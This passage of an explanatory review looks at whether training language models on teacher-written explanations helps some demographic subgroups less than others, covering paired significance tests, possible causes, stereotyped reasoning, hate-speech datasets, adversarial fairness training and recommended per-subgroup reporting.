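This is a known risk of distillation in general. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which compressing a model changed its social biases in ways standard scores did not reveal.

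### When a loss may be noise

Small subgroups also have noisy scores. With 150 cases, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{150}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points, so a fall of 3 points may be noise. If the scores before and after came from two separate sets of 150 cases, the difference between them would have a standard error of 5.7 points.

A paired test is more sensitive because it compares two models on the same cases. McNemar's test, for example, counts only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the label-only model gets 90 of the 150 cases right and the model trained with explanations gets 85. If the second model lost ten of those 90 cases and gained five others, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 30% of the time. If it lost five and gained none, the fall in accuracy would be the same, but the probability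 would be 6%, which is stronger evidence of a real loss.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, about 860 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point fall in accuracy. Without pairing, the same chance would require about 4,200 cases per model.

A paired test on two trained models can't show whether the same loss would appear if researchers trained them again. For example, the false-alarm rate of Alderete and colleagues' fully fine-tuned safety classifier varied widely between runs. Researchers therefore need to run each method several times and allow for the number of subgroups they check. With eight independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 34% chance that at least one will seem to change when none has.

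### Possible causes

An uneven gain could have at least five causes, each of which predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different headroom | Subgroups with lower baselines gain more points |
| Fewer training examples | Adding examples from the subgroup closes the gap |
| Worse explanations from the teacher | Rewriting the subgroup's explanations closes the gap |
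| Stereotypes in the explanations | Errors about the subgroup lean in the stereotyped direction |
| Explanations that stress common features | False alarms rise most where those features are most common |

Headroom can't explain the small subgroup's loss in the example above. Explanations removed a fifth of the large subgroup's errors, and removing the same share of the small subgroup's errors would have raised its accuracy from 60% to 68%.

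Gains could be uneven because some subgroups have too few training examples. A subgroup that supplies a tenth of the examples also supplies about a tenth of the loss, so training can reduce the total loss while that subgroup's own loss rises. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) cites research that attributes hate-speech detectors' bias against texts in African-American English to underrepresentation. But that research was about classifiers in general. None of the studies of explanation training varied the number of explained examples for one subgroup while keeping everything else the same, so this cause remains an inference.

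### Explanations that are worse for some groups

The dementia study offers a little direct evidence. *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper, breaks down the clinical expert's ratings of the teacher's explanations by the patient's sex.

| Quality rated | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8.67 | 8.00 |
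| Biomedical correctness | 8.33 | 7.00 |
| Relevance to dementia | 8.67 | 8.00 |
| Faithfulness to the record | 7.83 | 7.00 |

One person gave these ratings, and the paper does not report how many explanations were rated. Averages like 8.33 and 7.83 suggest only about three or six per sex. Su and colleagues attribute the difference largely to low scores for a single sample. If there were three explanations per sex, rating one of them four points lower would produce the whole gap in biomedical correctness.

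The paper does not report accuracy by sex, so readers can't tell whether the model predicted dementia less well in women. The comparison would have been fairly straightforward, because the researchers matched people without dementia to future patients by sex, so the disease was about equally common among the men and women in the data.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model had to justify it. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and number of distinct reasons.

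The study's main result is that the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, but the test is weak. It uses the absolute difference within each pair, which can't be negative, so any random variation counts as a disparity. If a measure varied at random along a normal curve, with no difference between groups, this method would give an effect size of 1.32. The effect sizes in the study are all smaller, ranging from 0.46 to 0.86. A better test would compare these pairs with pairs in which both names suggest the same group.

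The signed differences are more informative, since random variation tends to cancel out in them. Women received explanations 17.3 words longer than men's on average, with 1.25 more distinct reasons. People with Muslim names received 1.55 fewer reasons than people with Christian names, and slightly more complex language. These four differences were the only significant results among the 25 signed comparisons in the paper's table, and chance alone would produce about one. The religious comparison also uses only eight scenarios, each given to five models.

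Veldanda did not train any models on the explanations or measure accuracy, but the study is relevant to distillation because one of its five models was gpt-oss-120b, the teacher that Yan and colleagues used. If a teacher gives fewer reasons for one group, student models have less to learn from in those examples. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics or treat everyone equally may not help much, since they did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or complexity in the two models where he tried them.

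### Hate speech, without results by target

Hate-speech detection would be well suited to studying uneven gains, because many datasets record which group a text is about. In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) combined eight such datasets into 52,137 training examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from the correct label and human annotators' notes on the target group, the reasons for the label, or both. The researchers trained several models on this collection, then on up to 256 explained examples per label from each new dataset.

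The table compares the best of these models on each dataset with the same base model trained on all of that dataset's labels, without explanations. The scores are macro F1.

| Dataset | Labels only, full dataset | Explanations, 256 examples per label |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| HateXplain | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Latent Hate | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The explanations helped most with sorting implicit hate into six types. The paper doesn't report scores by target group, so the gain on implicit hate could have come from texts about only a few groups.

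The closest Nghiem and Daumé come to measuring subgroup differences is a check of whether the models' explanations named the right target. GPT-4 judged 200 explanations for each model on each dataset. At least one correct target appeared in 94% to 97% of explanations on HateCheck, 71% to 74% on HateXplain and only 45% to 51% on Latent Hate. Nghiem and Daumé caution that the datasets record targets differently, which may explain much of this variation. They don't break the results down by group, so it is unclear whether the models missed some targets more often than others.

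### Stereotypes in the reasoning

A student model that learns from stereotyped explanations might learn the stereotypes too. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) found that stereotypes appeared significantly more often in the reasoning behind wrong answers. The stereotypes may have caused the errors, or models may fall back on stereotypes when a question is hard.

Removing stereotyped explanations from the training data might not be enough to prevent biased answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. An explanation that looks fair can therefore accompany a biased answer.

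Direct evidence about training is mixed. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models fine-tuned on written reasoning with the instruction-tuned models they started from. On ordinary prompts, the share of stereotyped responses changed little, from 4.91% before fine-tuning to 4.46% after. In two adversarial tests, it rose from 1.82% to 6.85% when the prompt encouraged bias without naming a group, but fell from 26.55% to 19.86% when the prompt named one.

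*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) proposes reducing bias by fine-tuning models on reasoning about general reading-comprehension questions, without fairness labels. The theory is that some bias comes from flawed reasoning.

Writing out reasoning at test time can also change decisions about individuals without changing group averages much. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models on records from datasets on income, reoffending and credit default. Each record came in two versions that differed only in sex or race, and the models judged both with and without written reasoning.

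Reasoning raised the share of pairs in which the two versions received different answers from 1.7% to 8.6% of 41,404 pairs. It resolved 620 discrepancies and created 3,508, an imbalance that was significant for every model and dataset under McNemar's test. Yet the gap between groups in the rate of "yes" answers grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, never changing by more than 3.5 points. Many of the discrepancies probably cancelled out because some favoured one group and some the other.

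In one of the three models, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student, reasoning resolved 91 discrepancies and created 1,308. The student's poor performance when answering directly may exaggerate the contrast, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can't produce many discrepancies.

Some discrepancies between groups may come from sensitivity to wording rather than bias, because changing almost any word in a prompt can change the course of a long chain of reasoning. Testing pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a record number, would show how often this happens. A student model that answers directly avoids this source of inconsistency, although it may still have learned biases from the explanations it trained on.

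### Features that everyone shares

Even an accurate explanation can draw attention to features with little predictive value. In the dementia data, 83.3% of people in the test set with a history of delirium later developed dementia, compared with 22% overall. A record of delirium therefore multiplies the odds of dementia by about 18. If 60% of people who later develop dementia and 55% of other people had high blood pressure, it would multiply the odds by only $0.60/0.55 \approx 1.09$, but a doctor explaining a case of dementia could still reasonably mention high blood pressure.

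The explanation-first model that Su and colleagues trained gave too much weight to general signs of ill health, but any effect on subgroups is an inference. If high blood pressure is twice as common in healthy members of one subgroup as in those of another, a model that gives it too much weight will raise more false alarms in the first subgroup. That could happen even if the teacher explained every case equally well. The researchers could test this by counting false alarms separately for groups with different rates of general illness.

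### Training for evenness

Some researchers add a training target to narrow a gap between subgroups. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Its classifiers, like those in X-MuTeST, learned from marked words instead of written explanations.

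The study used integrated gradients to find the words that most influenced the classifier, then scored from 0 to 1 how well these matched the marked words. Its gap is the difference in this score between the best and worst of eight target groups, so it shows unevenness in the explanations rather than in accuracy.

Besides training the classifier to pick out the marked words, they added an adversary, a small network that tries to guess the target group from the classifier's internal state. The classifier learns to prevent this by minimising

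$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_{\text{words}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss. The minus sign rewards the classifier when the adversary guesses badly.

| Training | Macro F1 | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.058 |
| Labels and marked words | 0.732 | 0.052 |
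| Labels and adversary | 0.735 | 0.036 |
| Labels, marked words and adversary | 0.739 | 0.030 |

Marked words alone barely narrowed the gap, and most of the reduction came from the adversary. Raising $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ from 0.1 to 0.5 shrank the gap from 0.048 to 0.030 and slightly increased macro F1. The trade-off between accuracy and evenness appeared only at the strongest setting, 1.0, where the gap fell to 0.024 and macro F1 dropped from 0.739 to 0.733.

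These differences are small compared with inconsistencies in the paper, which also gives the label-only model a macro F1 of 0.691. Part of the gap is also noise, because the highest and lowest of eight measured averages would differ even if the true averages were equal. The paper's effect sizes imply that scores for individual posts have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the 27,566 entries were divided equally among the groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.015, half of the 0.030 that remained. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are less reliable for smaller groups, such as refugees.

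Spliethöver and colleagues measured accuracy by subgroup. Their model judged online posts on several aspects of social bias, such as whether a post was offensive. As a second task, it learned to recognise African-American English (AAE), so that it would not mistake features of the dialect for signs of offence. The table gives macro F1 in percent for four aspects, averaged over five training runs.

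| Aspect | Other texts, without dialect task | AAE, without dialect task | Other texts, with dialect task | AAE, with dialect task | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 85.4 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 80.8 | −2.4 |
| Intentionally offensive | 85.4 | 78.6 | 85.3 | 79.0 | −0.5 |
| Lewd | 86.1 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 83.6 | +1.4 |
| Aimed at a group | 86.3 | 75.5 | 86.7 | 76.0 | −0.1 |

The dialect task clearly narrowed the gap only for offensiveness, where the gain on African American English (AAE) was statistically significant. It widened the gap for lewdness and barely changed the largest gap, which was for posts aimed at a group.

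Training the model on all five aspects of bias together, with no dialect task, worked about as well. Its score for offensiveness in AAE rose to 81.6, and the gap shrank by 2.3 points. Extra training targets can therefore help a subgroup even when they weren't designed to, and explanations might do the same.

The dialect labels came from another classifier, which correctly labelled 74% of AAE texts and 81% of other texts in a balanced test. Its errors put some texts in the wrong subgroup, which probably makes the measured gaps smaller than the real ones.

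### Results to report for each subgroup

None of these studies reports worst-group accuracy (a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) before and after training on written explanations. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* addresses a related problem, a model's reliance on cues that happen to accompany a label in the training data. This reliance can harm a subgroup, for example if most of the AAE texts in a dataset are labeled "offensive". Ordinary distillation can make the problem worse. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), many student models relied on such cues more than their teachers did, even when the teachers had been trained to reduce bias.

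Researchers who train on explanations should report, for each subgroup:

- **Cases:** the number of training and test examples, and how often each label occurs.
- **Accuracy:** the label-only baseline and the score after training with explanations, each averaged over several runs.
- **Changed answers:** how many cases the model gained and lost, so that readers can apply a paired test.
- **Types of error:** false alarms and missed cases separately. Without the dialect task, Spliethöver and colleagues' model wrongly flagged 37.2% of inoffensive AAE texts but only 19.0% of other inoffensive texts.
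- **Explanations:** their average length and ratings of their quality, with the number of explanations rated.
- **Unusable answers:** how often the model failed to give a label. Pan and colleagues had to drop 3,570 of 5,000 pairs for the R1 student on reoffending, mostly because it refused to answer without reasoning.

Choosing the subgroups before looking at the results prevents researchers from reporting only the ones that changed. Datasets such as HateXplain already record the target group, so researchers can calculate most of the subgroup figures from existing predictions.
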